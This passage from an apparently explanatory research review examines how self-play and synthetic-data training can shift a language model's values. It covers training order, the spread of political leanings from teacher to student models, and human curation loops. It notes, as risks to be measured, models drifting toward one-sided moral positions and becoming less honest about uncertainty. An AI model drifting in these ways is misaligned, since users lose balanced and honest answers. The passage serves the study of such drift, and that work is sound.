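| Imitation, DPO, GRPO | Weakest | No mixture works for some models |
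| Imitation, GRPO, DPO | Strong | No mixture works for some models |

GRPO amplified least when it came last, possibly because it gets little training signal from a model that nearly always gives the same answer. That would also make an existing preference hard to remove. Having the models reason before answering also kept their opinions much closer to the training mixture. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) likewise found that different preference-training algorithms led to different values even with identical preference data.

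Models with similar opinions can also differ in how firmly they hold them, which a test of opinions alone would miss. Liu and colleagues told versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained in two stages to ignore their earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Versions that had favored Democrats since the first stage switched on 14% of the questions where they had sided with Democrats. Those that started out neutral and came to favor Democrats only in the second stage switched on 39%.

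Values can spread even through unrelated tasks. Liu and colleagues had teacher models with known leanings answer 5,000 mathematics, common-sense or general knowledge questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models moved toward their teacher's opinions. So filtering opinions out of self-written tasks may not stop a model's values from passing to the next round. But because a self-play model learns from itself, this result better explains how its values could persist than how they could grow stronger.

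### When people choose what the model learns from

One possible safeguard is to have people choose which outputs go back into training. In a common model of such choices, a person picks an output with probability proportional to exp(*r*), where *r* is how much they like it. Given two letters with *r* values of 1 and 0, they pick the first about 73% of the time. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Ferbach and colleagues that if this selection continues round after round, a single model's outputs can converge to the ones people like most.

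The same reasoning should apply when a model chooses the outputs, except that they would then converge to whatever that model rates highest. The result also doesn't guarantee variety, since outputs that people like slightly less can disappear along with the bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues studied two models that also train on each other's outputs. Each learns from a mix of real data, synthetic data and synthetic data chosen by people. The researchers proved that the two models settle at a stable point if every round includes enough real data. At that point, however, more human selection for one model can make its outputs suit its own users less well.

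Suppose one chatbot's users like warm letters and another's like brief ones. Selecting more strongly for the letters its users prefer makes the first chatbot's letters warmer, and some of them enter the second chatbot's training data. This changes the second chatbot's letters, which then enter the first chatbot's training data. Depending on how the second chatbot changed, this can strengthen, cancel or reverse the first chatbot's gain in warmth.

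The proof assumes that each model's loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of large neural networks, but Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments without that assumption. The effect also requires a second model whose outputs are fed back to the first. A self-play system with separately trained models could meet that condition, though the theorem doesn't cover a Proposer rewarded for difficulty.

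### Measuring values before and after self-play

Little of this evidence comes from self-play on open-ended tasks. Yu and colleagues warn that self-play could accumulate biases and reinforce unsafe reasoning, but they don't compare a model's refusals, honesty or values before and after training. They measured the variety of Proposers' requests with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of request a set contains. Requests generated without starting examples scored 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5, compared with 20.0 for a set of 175 existing tasks and 29.1 for requests prompted with examples from across a whole dataset. Human-derived examples can therefore make tasks more varied, but these scores don't measure how variety changes over rounds of self-play.

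The main evaluations of Language Self-Play, POP, SCOPE, G-Zero and J-Zero cover answer quality, instruction following and reasoning. J-Zero's ten rounds included a benchmark with some safety questions, but that benchmark tested the Judge, not the Solver. A Solver could improve on all the main tests while becoming less willing to admit uncertainty or more inclined to take one side of a moral question. There is therefore little direct evidence about value drift in these systems.

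A direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could save the model after every round and give each saved model the same survey questions, requests it ought to refuse, and tasks that are harder to finish honestly. They would need a comparison model trained for equally long on human-written tasks, and several runs with different random seeds, because the seed affected the results so much in the experiments by Roe and colleagues. They could also write a few hundred versions of the nurse's question, varying the savings, family and reasons for leaving, and count how often each saved model recommends becoming a teacher.
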